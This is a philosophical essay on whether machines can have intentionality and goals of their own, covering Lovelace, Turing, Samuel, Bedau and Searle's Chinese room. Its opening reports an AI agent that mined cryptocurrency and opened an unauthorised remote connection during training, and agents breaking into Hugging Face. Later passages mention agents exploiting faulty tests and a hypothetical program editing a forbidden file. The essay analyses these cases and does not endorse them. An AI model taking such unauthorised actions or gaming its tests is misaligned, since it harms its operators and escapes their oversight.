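# Whether machines could have intentionality of their own

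## What the question asks

Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about where it comes from. Since computers arrived, they have also argued about whether a machine could have intentionality of its own, or whether all of a machine's meaning and purpose must come from the people who build and use it.

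In *Let It Flow* (December 2025), a research team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an AI agent on its training servers had diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. The team had not asked for these actions, and none of the tasks it had set required them. It found out only because a firewall raised an alarm.

heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* said the agent had "developed a mind of its own". The team wrote of "instrumental side effects" of training, a phrase that is ambiguous about whether the mining served a purpose. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the mining to "convergent instrumental goals", safety researchers' term for goals, such as getting money and computing power, that would help with almost any other goal. Descriptions also differed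 after a larger incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of "dangerous actions that no human directed", while the security researcher Alan Woodward told Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

The evidence on the mining is thin because it rests on the team's own short account. Journalists took the agent to be ROME, the model the team was building. But a commenter in the online discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* noticed that the team describes the episode in its chapter on collecting data, not the one on training. The team collected data by running several models, so a model other than ROME may have done the mining. Which model it was matters little for working out what such an act would amount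 to.

### Intentionality and intention

Medieval philosophers coined the word "intentionality" from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at, and Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century, as Dennett and Haugeland (1987) recount in *Intentionality*. Brentano held that every mental state has an object, as when we love something or affirm or deny something in judgement, and that nothing physical has an object in this way. Some philosophers have used his claim to argue that the mind cannot be the brain, though the argument has never won general agreement. The claim would rule out intentionality in computers because they are physical, but it would rule it out in brains for the same reason, so it cannot by itself distinguish people from machines.

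Dennett and Haugeland pick out three ways in which aboutness differs from ordinary relations. If Ann is sitting next to Bob, she would still be Ann if she sat elsewhere, but a belief about a frog would be a different belief if it were about a house. Ann can sit next to Bob only if both of them exist, but children can believe in Santa Claus although he doesn't exist. A belief also depends on how the believer picks out its object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, a stone that hits Jones also hits the Strangler, but someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Strangler is harmless.

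An intention is narrower than intentionality. It is a state that aims to bring something about and guides action towards it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, intentions have a distinctive role in causing actions that beliefs, hopes and fears do not have. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats an intention as one example of intentionality among many, no more essential to it than a belief is.

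Aboutness can occur without aiming. Someone who believes that London is crowded is not thereby trying to do anything. Aiming without aboutness is much harder to make sense of, because to aim at something is to be in a state directed at it, and usually at something that does not exist yet. This is why the two keep coming up together in the debate over machines. If the mining agent had a goal of its own, presumably some state inside it was about mining, money or computing power. If no state inside it was about anything, it had a "goal" only in a figurative sense.

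### Original and derived intentionality

Few people would deny that a computer's states are about things in some sense, since a bank's computer holds records about customers. People disagree about where this aboutness comes from. Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has because people use or interpret it in a certain way. Original intentionality, which some authors call intrinsic, is aboutness that a state does not get from anyone's use or interpretation. Speaks defines it as intentionality that cannot be explained by other intentional phenomena.

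The standard example of original intentionality is the thought that it is raining, which is about rain even if nobody reads it or uses it. A map is about a place only if people read it or use it that way. In *Intentionality*, Ellis imagines a slab of rock whose natural markings happen to match the layout of a town. The slab represents nothing. But when someone makes a stencil of the markings and gives it to a friend who is going to the town, the same lines become a map.

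A thermometer is a less clear case. Its mercury rises with heat whether or not anyone looks, so the reading has a connection to temperature that ink on paper lacks. But suppose the sun heats the bulb and the reading climbs well above the temperature of the air. Nothing in the thermometer determines whether it is wrong about the air or right about the bulb. We call the reading wrong because we hung the thermometer up to measure the air. Misrepresenting something, as opposed to being broken, requires a standard of correctness, and here we supply it. On the usual view, the thermometer therefore has no intentionality of its own, just as the map has none.

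Dennett and Haugeland imagine an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might take it for a person, but it is still a tool and "has no goals of its own" beyond the borrowed one of answering us correctly. A chess computer has a slightly less slavish goal, to beat its opponent, and it has internal states that represent the board. We still say that it is our toy and that its aboutness comes from us. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument". They are right, because the examples rely on a judgment that most people share and don't show what would have to change for people to judge differently.

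Calling intentionality "original" leaves open whether it can be explained in other terms. Speaks reports that most recent philosophers expect to explain it through such things as causes or biological functions, and quotes Jerry Fodor: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." The term also allows that someone made the thing that has the intentionality. Parents make children, but children's thoughts are not about whatever their parents say they are about. Likewise, the fact that a machine has designers does not by itself show that its states derive their meaning from the designers.

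Some philosophers reject the distinction between original and derived intentionality. According to Ellis, they reason that evolution produced us much as we produce artefacts, so there is no ground for treating our intentionality as more basic than that of artefacts. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four claims in Daniel Dennett's case against original intentionality and argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. Two of those claims are that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between the two kinds. These are hard to reconcile, since "only derived" means little without the distinction.

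### Programs, training and agents

A program is a set of instructions for a computer, and for most of the history of computing, people wrote those instructions by hand. If a payroll program deducts too much tax, someone can find the line that causes the error and perhaps the person who wrote it. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, says of such programs, and of much traditional AI, that "you only get out what you put in". He contrasts them with networks of simple connected units, where the designer specifies only the low-level workings and hopes that something complex will result.

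Such a network contains numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. A large system has billions of them. Engineers choose the layout, the examples and a way to score the results. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network on the examples, works out which small changes to the numbers would improve the score, makes those changes and repeats the process. People write this procedure but not the numbers it produces, and they can't look up the reason for a behaviour in those numbers as they could look up a line of code.

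A language model is a network of this kind that engineers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. By itself it only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands, runs them on a computer, and feeds the results back to the model so it can continue. The agents in *Let It Flow* repeat this loop of planning, acting, observing and revising, often for many turns.

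Each of the team's practice tasks combines a written request, a fixed software environment and automatic tests of the result. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes the actions that led to a good score more likely in future. People's wishes therefore shape the agent partly through a score, which can fail to reflect them. The team warns that an agent trained with faulty tests learns to exploit their weaknesses instead of doing the task.

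### Five senses of "not required by a human"

When people say that no human required something a machine did, they may mean any of the following.

1. Nobody wrote the step. No line of code and no instruction specified the action.
2. Nobody foresaw the outcome. The makers did not expect it, and perhaps could not have.
3. Nobody asked for the sub-goal. A sub-goal is something that a system pursues because it serves another goal, and people had asked only for the other goal.
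4. The act went against instructions. Someone had ruled it out, and the system did it anyway.
5. No human stands behind the final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for itself, and in this sense no person supplied it, whether by request, by design or by the choice of a score.

The first four can all hold without the fifth. Suppose an engineer trains a chess program to win and tells it not to change the file that stores the position. In one game, the program gives up its queen to trap the enemy king in a corner. Nobody wrote that move, foresaw it, or asked for the king to end up there. In the next game, the program edits the file to put its opponent in a losing position, which also violates an instruction. In both games it is trying to win, as the engineer built it to do. When it edits the file, it puts one human demand ahead of another, but it still has no goal that a human did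 not supply.

The fifth sense also requires a goal. A river flows to the sea without human direction, but it is not trying to get there.

The mining agent fits the first two senses, since nobody wrote the step and the team calls the behaviour unanticipated. Whether it fits the third depends on whether the mining served a further goal, and the team does not name one. It fits the fourth in part, because its acts broke the company's security policy, though the team does not report that the task prompts forbade them. For the fifth, the published facts are compatible with several explanations. The mining may have been a roundabout means to a better score. It may have been behaviour picked up from text about servers, with no goal behind it. Or training may have accidentally produced a goal that nobody chose, which would leave open whether the people who chose the score stand behind that goal.

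### Weak and strong emergence

People often call behaviour of this sort emergent, a word that covers two claims of very different strength.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules governing the parts and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Nothing in the rule refers to movement, but it produces gliders, five-cell shapes that pass through four phases and end up one square further along the diagonal. Another five-cell shape, the R pentomino, spreads outwards and throws off gliders, and Bedau knew of no way to tell whether it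 would grow for ever except to run it.

In practice, this means people find a weakly emergent pattern only by running the system. Bedau's definition is stricter, since it requires that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports critics' reply that this definition captures only a limit on what we can know. Chalmers's version is more or less about such a limit, since he calls a pattern weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the rules.

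A property is strongly emergent if it does not follow, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic". In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) holds that weak emergence is compatible with the view that everything is physical and that strong emergence is not.

Nobody has shown that anything a computer does is more than weakly emergent. Given the program, the trained numbers, the inputs and any random draws, each step follows from the one before. But weak emergence doesn't settle whether a machine has intentionality. A glider is weakly emergent, yet it isn't about anything and doesn't want anything, so weak emergence is not enough for a mind. It may not rule one out either, because Bedau lists our own mental life, which presumably arises from the chemistry of neurons, among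 the apparent cases of emergence. If human thought is weakly emergent too, weak emergence cannot disqualify a machine. Whether people had to run the system to find a behaviour is relevant to whether anyone wrote or foresaw it, but hardly relevant to whose goal it served.

### Five views of the case

Those who hold that machines only carry out human purposes would trace the mining to the team that built the agent, set its tasks and chose its rewards, and would call it a fault in a tool. Those who hold that following rules cannot produce meaning would say that the agent manipulated symbols, some of which happened to start a mining program, and that the symbols meant something to the engineers who read the logs but nothing to the agent. Dennett, who thinks human purposes are derived too, would take what he calls the intentional stance. If treating the agent as wanting computing power lets us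 predict what it does, then on his view it wants computing power in much the same sense that we want things. On the view that selection and training give states their meaning, the answer depends on the agent's history, including whether training kept the states behind the mining because of some effect they had or only as a by-product. Those who reserve goals for living things would say that the agent had nothing at stake, since it does not have to keep itself in existence and could not benefit from the coins it mined.

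## The view that machines only carry out human purposes

The idea that a machine can do only what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. Its operators would use punched cards to specify the operations and the columns of numbers to use. In Note G, the last of the set, Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

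She ended the note by explaining how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on the earlier ones. Twenty-five operation cards were enough for the entire sequence, because the engine could reuse some of them. At one point, its next step depended on whether a result was zero. The engine would in a sense choose between two courses, but Lovelace had specified both and the condition for taking each.

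Lovelace did not think people had to know the results in advance. In Note F, she wrote that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as people knew which operations to perform. She thought this might be its greatest value. People could even invent a series arbitrarily and have the engine work on it, which would give numbers nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining. In her view, a result could be new to everyone and still not originate with the engine.

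She was describing one machine, and she wrote about mathematical truths and not about purposes. To get from her remark to a general claim about purposes takes an argument like this:

1. Everything a machine does follows from instructions that people gave it.
2. Whatever follows from instructions originates with the people who gave them, not with the thing that carries them out.
3. A purpose is a machine's own only if it originates with the machine.
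4. So no machine has a purpose of its own.

Lovelace asserted something close to premise 1. Most of her critics have attacked that premise by pointing to machines that surprise their makers or learn things their makers did not teach them. Premise 2 makes a separate claim about who owns the effects of an instruction, but it is easy to miss because it sounds like a restatement of premise 1.

### Turing's replies

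Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, turned Lovelace's remark into the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had done a calculation in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought that people who denied this were assuming that anyone who learns a fact sees all of its consequences at once, which nobody does. For example, someone who knows how to multiply still has to work out the product of two ten-digit numbers, even though the numbers determine it.

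A defender of Lovelace can accept all this and answer that the surprise only shows our ignorance. That is right about surprise, since even the R pentomino in the Game of Life, which has no purposes, can surprise people. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, points out that Lovelace's notes never mention surprise, and argues that Turing changed the subject. Surprise can occur without originality, and originality without surprise, since someone who follows a recipe exactly can surprise a whole audience and an artist can break every convention without surprising anyone.

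Turing went further in a BBC broadcast the following year, which Delacroix quotes. If a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. Delacroix objects that an attentive mother may be unable to predict what her toddler will do next, but nobody calls the toddler original for that reason. Trivial surprises, such as those from Turing's botched calculations, come from our limited ability to store and process information. Delacroix separates these from the rarer surprises that make us question how we understand ourselves or the world.

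But if an observer's surprise is evidence only about the observer, so is a lack of surprise. A woman who orders the same coffee every morning surprises nobody at the counter, but the choice is still her own. Likewise, being able to predict everything a machine would do would not show that its purposes belonged to someone else. The rejoinder therefore defeats Turing's reply without supporting Lovelace's conclusion.

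Turing's other reply concerned learning, and Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, quotes it at length. Turing suggested that instead of writing a program to imitate an adult's mind, people should write one to imitate a child's and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He saw that this sounds paradoxical, because if a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, learning seemingly can't change them. He answered that these complete rules never change. Learning changes other rules, which he described as less pretentious and valid only for a time. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States, which lays down how Congress makes laws but doesn't specify details such as this year's tax rates.

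This reply weakens the argument more. A learning machine's behaviour still follows from its fixed rules and its history, but its history is not a set of instructions. When a program plays thousands of games against itself, no person decides how each game turns out. Premise 1 remains true only if "instructions" covers everything that happens to the machine during training. Premise 2 then becomes hard to believe, because we would have to credit the person who started the program with everything it learned from its games.

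### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years later, the same disagreement appeared in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he urged readers to reject the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He thought this belief made people complacent, because they took it to mean that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing.

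Wiener's evidence was game-playing machines. A simple one gives fixed weights to such things as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine also goes back over the record of past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener said that such machines could beat the person who had programmed them at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He said that they were original in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy, though they could consider only the factors that people had given them.

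Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but he worried that a machine could finish its task long before anyone worked out how it did so. He wrote that such programming deprives the designer of an effective understanding of what "the real tactical intentions" of many of the machine's operations may be.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program of this kind at IBM, replied that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his letter. Samuel argued that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must either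 believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

The two men disagreed less about whose purposes machines serve than the tone of the letter suggests. In Wiener's own examples of danger, machines do exactly what people set them to do, but people have stated the goal badly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output fills its owner's warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. A machine trained on war games wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival. In 1952, Wiener had written that the machine offered no danger of "an independent will and purpose", only that of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quoted that passage and thought its conclusion still valid, but complained that people who followed Wiener's point of view were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

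Wiener and Samuel did disagree about understanding, and Wiener's point is a problem for Samuel. If a machine's tactical intentions are really the programmer's, then the programmer has intentions that he doesn't know about and couldn't describe. People do sometimes have motives they fail to recognise, but nobody would explain a checkers program's move by its programmer's unconscious motives. Samuel's argument therefore has to rely almost entirely on his other category, subsidiary intentions.

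His choice between magic and illusion also leaves out the view, held by many people, that human action has ordinary physical causes and that people really do want things and decide to act. Samuel assumed that anything that works mechanically can't have a will. If he was right, this casts doubt on human wills too. If he was wrong, he needs another reason to deny that a machine could have one.

### Samuel's own program

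The letter is odd coming from Samuel, because his program is one of the best early examples of a machine that surpassed its maker. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The program ran on an IBM 704. It looked a few moves ahead, listed the positions that could result, and gave each one a score. It then worked backwards from the scores to find its best available move, assuming that its opponent would always choose the branch that was worst for the program. To score a position, it measured several features, multiplied each measurement by a weight, and added up the results. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features besides the number of pieces. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

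In the learning version, the program played against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the new one. Alpha also kept a record of how well each feature predicted errors in the earlier scores. If the earlier score was too low, the features that had counted for the position gained credit in this record, and over time their weights rose. If the score was too high, the opposite happened. Features that repeatedly proved least useful went to the bottom of the reserve list, and others replaced them. Beta's weights stayed fixed during each game. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

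In one early series of 28 games, the program started with equal weights on 16 arbitrarily chosen features and replaced features 29 times. Samuel had not known which features mattered most, or even whether some should count for or against a player. Strong players seemed to use concepts that he could not define well enough to program, and he had found some of his own features more or less by accident.

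However, Samuel had fixed one thing that learning could not change. The program always treated having more pieces than its opponent as an advantage. Samuel noted that if he had reversed the sign of the term for this advantage, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning would only have made it better at giving them away. He described the term as in effect one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. The program also could not invent features of its own, because nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so. Samuel knew what he had put into the program when he wrote that nothing comes out which has not been put in.

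### Whose intention is the sacrifice?

The disagreement is easier to describe precisely with a hypothetical program that scores a position only by how many more pieces and how many more free moves it has than its opponent. Its programmer, a cautious player, starts it with a weight of 10 on pieces and 1 on moves. The program then plays thousands of games against itself, keeping whatever changes to the weights help it win, and ends up with 8 on pieces and 2 on moves. Suppose it then reaches a position where it can either keep a threatened piece and have few free moves, or give up the piece and have more.

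| Option | Lead in pieces | Lead in free moves | Score with the author's weights | Score after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the piece | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Give it up | −1 | +5 | −5 | +2 |

The program would have kept the piece with the author's weights, but after self-play it gives the piece up. It does so in this position whenever the weight on pieces is less than seven times the weight on moves.

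The program's author did not intend this sacrifice. He didn't foresee it, and he would have kept the piece if someone had shown him the position. Any attitude he had towards such pieces favored keeping them. He did intend to make a program that wins, and Samuel would presumably call the sacrifice a subsidiary intention, derived from that aim by rules the author wrote.

Calling the intention behind the sacrifice "derived" can mean that the author's wish helped to cause the sacrifice, which is true but does not tell us whose intention it was. It can also mean that the intention still belongs to the author. Suppose a general orders a lieutenant to take a hill, and the lieutenant decides to go round by the river. The lieutenant would not have made this decision without the order, and it serves the general's goal, but it is still the lieutenant's decision, and the general may know nothing of it.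 A subsidiary intention normally belongs to whoever worked out that it would serve the larger goal, and in the checkers game no person worked that out.

It doesn't follow that the intention belongs to the program. The program picked the larger of two numbers, and perhaps there was no intention at all, only a move that looks intentional to people who play checkers. The formula used to choose the move contains nothing about winning, which affects the choice only through self-play, where results determine which weights are kept. This raises the question of original intentionality again, namely whether the numbers are about pieces and moves for the program itself or only for people who know how to read them. Still, "the programmer's intention" is a poor description of the sacrifice. The sacrifice meets the first three of the five senses in which a human may not have required something, because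 nobody wrote it, foresaw it or asked for the sub-goal behind it. The programmer did, however, supply the final goal.

Samuel could fairly object that the example lets learning change the weight on pieces, which his own program did not allow. But he fixed that weight because he took it to define the task. In the example, the rule that keeps whatever wins defines the task, and the program's author wrote that rule. Samuel's claim is strongest for the task and weakest for the means, wherever the designer draws the line between them.

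### Derived agency

The modern form of the view applies the distinction between original and derived intentionality to action. As Berkich states it, a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. On this view, a Mars rover that drives around a rock extends the agency of the engineers who built it, much as a long pole extends a person's reach.

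Supporting such a claim requires naming a property that original agents must have and machines cannot have. Berkich takes his example from a 1981 argument by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. Baker held that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that to intend something is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". This requires a first-person perspective, which no amount of third-person information about oneself can supply. For example, Oedipus can sincerely demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he himself is the killer. Baker argued that a machine has only third-person information and rules for transforming it, so it can never arrive at a first-person perspective.

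Berkich mainly replies that this asks too much of intentions. A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger has no time to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it, yet he climbs it intentionally. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which people act with an intention when they favour some outcome and believe the action will bring it about, and this attitude and belief together cause the action in the right way. The last condition excludes lucky accidents. Suppose that Smith wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. A hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's wish and belief caused him to board, and he got what he wanted, but only because of the hijacking.

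This account doesn't require the agent to think "I". The agent needs a belief about what its own action will do, but Berkich argues that it can have one by representing itself, without being conscious of itself. Baker later moved in this direction. She distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective from the full human one, and allowed that a dog that wants a bone and digs where it buried one is reasoning from its own point of view.

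Berkich also thinks that Baker had too simple a picture of programming. He describes a wind-up toy car that follows a route set by the notches in a plastic disc. If every program were like the disc, machines could only go where their programmers sent them. But machines have sensors and can learn by trial and error, as if the car could cut its own notches when it ran into something. Programs can also write other programs, and people can breed programs by copying and mutating them and discarding the failures. Berkich says that programs produced in either of these ways have, in a real sense, no programmer.

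That goes too far, since someone still wrote the procedure and decided what would count as a failure. Berkich's better example is the pair of Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but they made their own maps, compared possible routes for slopes and obstacles, and took one. Berkich calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort" and admits that showing a computer can have beliefs and attitudes takes further argument. In Davidson's account, intentions are formed from beliefs and attitudes, so a rover has intentions only if some of its states are already about the ground in front of it. Berkich shows that having a designer does not prevent a machine from forming intentions, but he does not show that any machine has formed one, and people still chose the rovers' destinations.

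### The better Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, agreed with Lovelace and tried to turn her remark into a test that a machine might one day pass. He thought that a program that sounds human enough to fool people may only show how cunning its creators were (Mind Matters, *Thinking Machines?*, 2020). Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci made the same complaint in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) about Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. They wrote that programs built to do well at the game had become shallow tricks and that the programs' makers knew this.

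Their test therefore depends on what the system's human architect knows. Roughly, the system passes when the architect cannot explain how it produced an output. According to meghan elizabeth, in *The Lovelace Test Is Better Than the Turing Test At Detecting AI*, a post on the discussion site Slashdot, the output also can't be a hardware fluke. Without this condition, a machine could count as thinking because of a fault such as a loose wire.

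If the architect can trace a story back to sentences and plot rules that he typed in, he has good reason to think that the story came from him. But his failure to trace it is much weaker evidence that it came from the machine, because the failure depends as much on him as on the system. The same program may stop passing the test if a more patient engineer examines it, even if its code hasn't changed. Mark Riedl, who proposed a revised version of the test, made the related criticism that the original sets no clear or measurable parameters, according to R&D World.

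The test is easier or harder to pass depending on what counts as accounting for an output. If the architect has to explain in ordinary terms why a network produced one sentence and not another, large language models pass constantly, since nobody chose the billions of numbers that determine what they write. A weather simulation might also pass by producing a storm its programmers can't explain, though a simulated storm has no purposes. On this reading, things without purposes would defy explanation about as often as things with them, so an architect's failure to explain an output is hardly evidence that the machine has purposes of its own. If the architect only has to describe the training procedure and show that each step follows from the one before, no ordinary program will ever pass. People might not pass either, if neuroscience could one day explain a brain in the same way.

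Explaining an action can support the claim that someone did it on purpose. If a colleague leaves a meeting early, learning that she wanted to catch the last train explains why she left and gives us more reason to call it intentional. Similarly, an explanation of a machine's output that cited a goal and a plan inside the machine would be better evidence of agency than our inability to explain the output, although on this test it would count against the machine.

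### Designers, parents and teachers

The argument from Lovelace's remark still lacks support for premise 2. It has to show that a goal you cause a system to have remains yours, and as a general rule that is false. A chess teacher may deliberately give a pupil the ambition to win tournaments, but if the two later play each other, the pupil wants the teacher to lose and the teacher doesn't. Parents likewise bring up children to care about music or honesty, and nobody concludes that the children's love of music belongs to the parents. Some philosophers extend the comparison and treat evolution as our designer.

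Designers may have more control over machines than parents have over children, but that would not show that machines have no goals of their own. Lovelace specified every operation on her cards, which no parent can do with a child, but nobody specifies the numbers in a trained network either. And if a parent did shape a child's desires in minute detail, we would find it sinister, but we would still think the child had desires. Similarly, if a hypnotist implants a craving for oranges, we might blame the hypnotist for what happens next and say that the craving is out of character, but the subject still craves oranges. Who is responsible for a goal is a separate question from who has it, and people who hold this view often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second.

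A more promising difference is that children grow up to question what they have learned. Delacroix draws on a distinction between the autonomy of a pupil who has mastered long division, which a chess computer shares, and the creative autonomy of someone who can challenge the rules. A defender of the view could hold that a goal becomes someone's own only when they can reject it. That would exclude small children and dogs, who want things but cannot question what they want. It would also mean that any machine able to revise its goals could have goals of its own, whoever built it.

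Delacroix quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams on how people come to own their outlook on the world. Williams wrote that we can accept an outlook as ours "just because of the history that has made it ours", since the same history made us. On this account, people can have views and goals of their own without having chosen the history that formed them. But there has to be someone for the history to shape. A child can already see, want and understand things when the lessons begin, while a programmer may be starting without any such mind. That is a serious reason to resist comparing machines with children, but it depends on what the child has and the machine lacks, rather than on the machine's having a designer. What the machine lacks might be a grasp of what its symbols mean or, as those who reserve goals for living things would say, a life to keep going.

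## The view that following rules cannot produce meaning

People can follow rules correctly without knowing what the rules are for. In 1948, Turing described a chess program he had written in ordinary language for a person to carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that the person did not need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stood for chess moves. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) used the same idea to argue that no computer understands anything just because it runs a program. Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying minds.

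### The Chinese room

Searle took his example from programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers that he didn't, although this is never stated in the story. The program can do this because it contains information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI took such answers to show that the computer understood the story.

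Searle tested this by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Then they pass him a third batch and more rules, which specify the shapes he should hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the rules "a program" and what he hands back "answers".

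In time, he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the program doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, since it has nothing he doesn't have in the room. A better program wouldn't help, because he could follow that one the same way.

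He later set out the argument as a series of premises, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives in their 1990 form. In slightly expanded wording, they are:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about rain.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor guarantees it.
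4. So running a program is not enough by itself to give something a mind.

The room is meant to support premise 3, but several critics object to how the argument treats programs. Dennett notes that a program lying on a shelf can't even add, so any understanding would have to belong to a machine running it. Chalmers parodies the argument by reasoning that recipes are purely formal, that form is not enough for crumbliness, and that following a recipe therefore can't produce a crumbly cake. Searle can reply that a recipe calls for flour and heat, while the same program can run on silicon chips, on water pipes, or on stones and a roll of toilet paper, so whatever the program guarantees must hold for all of these. This reply defends the argument's conclusion, but only because that conclusion is narrow, since some machines that run programs might still understand things because of how they are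 built or what they are connected to.

Searle insisted that machines could think. "We are precisely such machines," he wrote. He held that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, much as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis. He thought an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and he considered it an empirical question whether a Martian's brain made of different stuff would too. But he denied that a program could supply the causal powers by itself, and he pointed out that a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. Some simulations, however, do produce the real thing, as when a computer that simulates a mathematician proving a theorem produces a proof. The rainstorm comparison helps Searle only if understanding is more like rain than like a proof, and he never identified the causal powers that would settle this.

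### The systems reply

According to the most common reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a larger system that does. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answered by having the man memorise the whole system. He now does every step in his head, so no part of the system is outside him, but he still doesn't know that the Chinese stories are about hamburgers. Searle thought that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him can. He also objected that if inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

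The best response is that the memorised program might produce a second mind in the same head. In an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole imagines people asking in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what he had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle or express his opinions. A single program could even answer in Chinese as one person and in Korean as another, each of whom denies knowing the other's language, so they can't both be Searle. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand it is no evidence that nobody does.

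The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a person could carry out the steps and produce an understanding that doesn't involve his own consciousness. He may be right, but this is a judgment of plausibility, and Searle's argument was supposed to offer more than that. The response shows that "nothing here understands" does not follow from "I don't understand". It does not show that a second mind exists, because a program that understood nothing could also describe a breakfast that nobody ate.

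### The robot reply

Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for.

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out make the legs move. He knows neither fact and keeps matching symbols by their shapes. He also noted that the robot reply conflicts with strong AI as he had defined it, because it makes understanding depend on something besides a program.

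Jerry Fodor agreed that running the right program was not enough to produce meaning. But he thought Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong connection between symbols and the world, not that every connection would fail. This seems right, because Searle's answer again relies on one part of the system not knowing what the symbols mean, and people can see hamburgers even though the optic nerve doesn't understand the signals it carries.

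Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones. On the usual view, a thermometer's causal connection with temperature is not enough for meaning, so defenders of the robot reply must say what else is required. Ruth Millikan looks for it in the history that explains why a state was kept. Searle was right about programs, but the robot reply leaves open whether a machine with suitable connections could understand.

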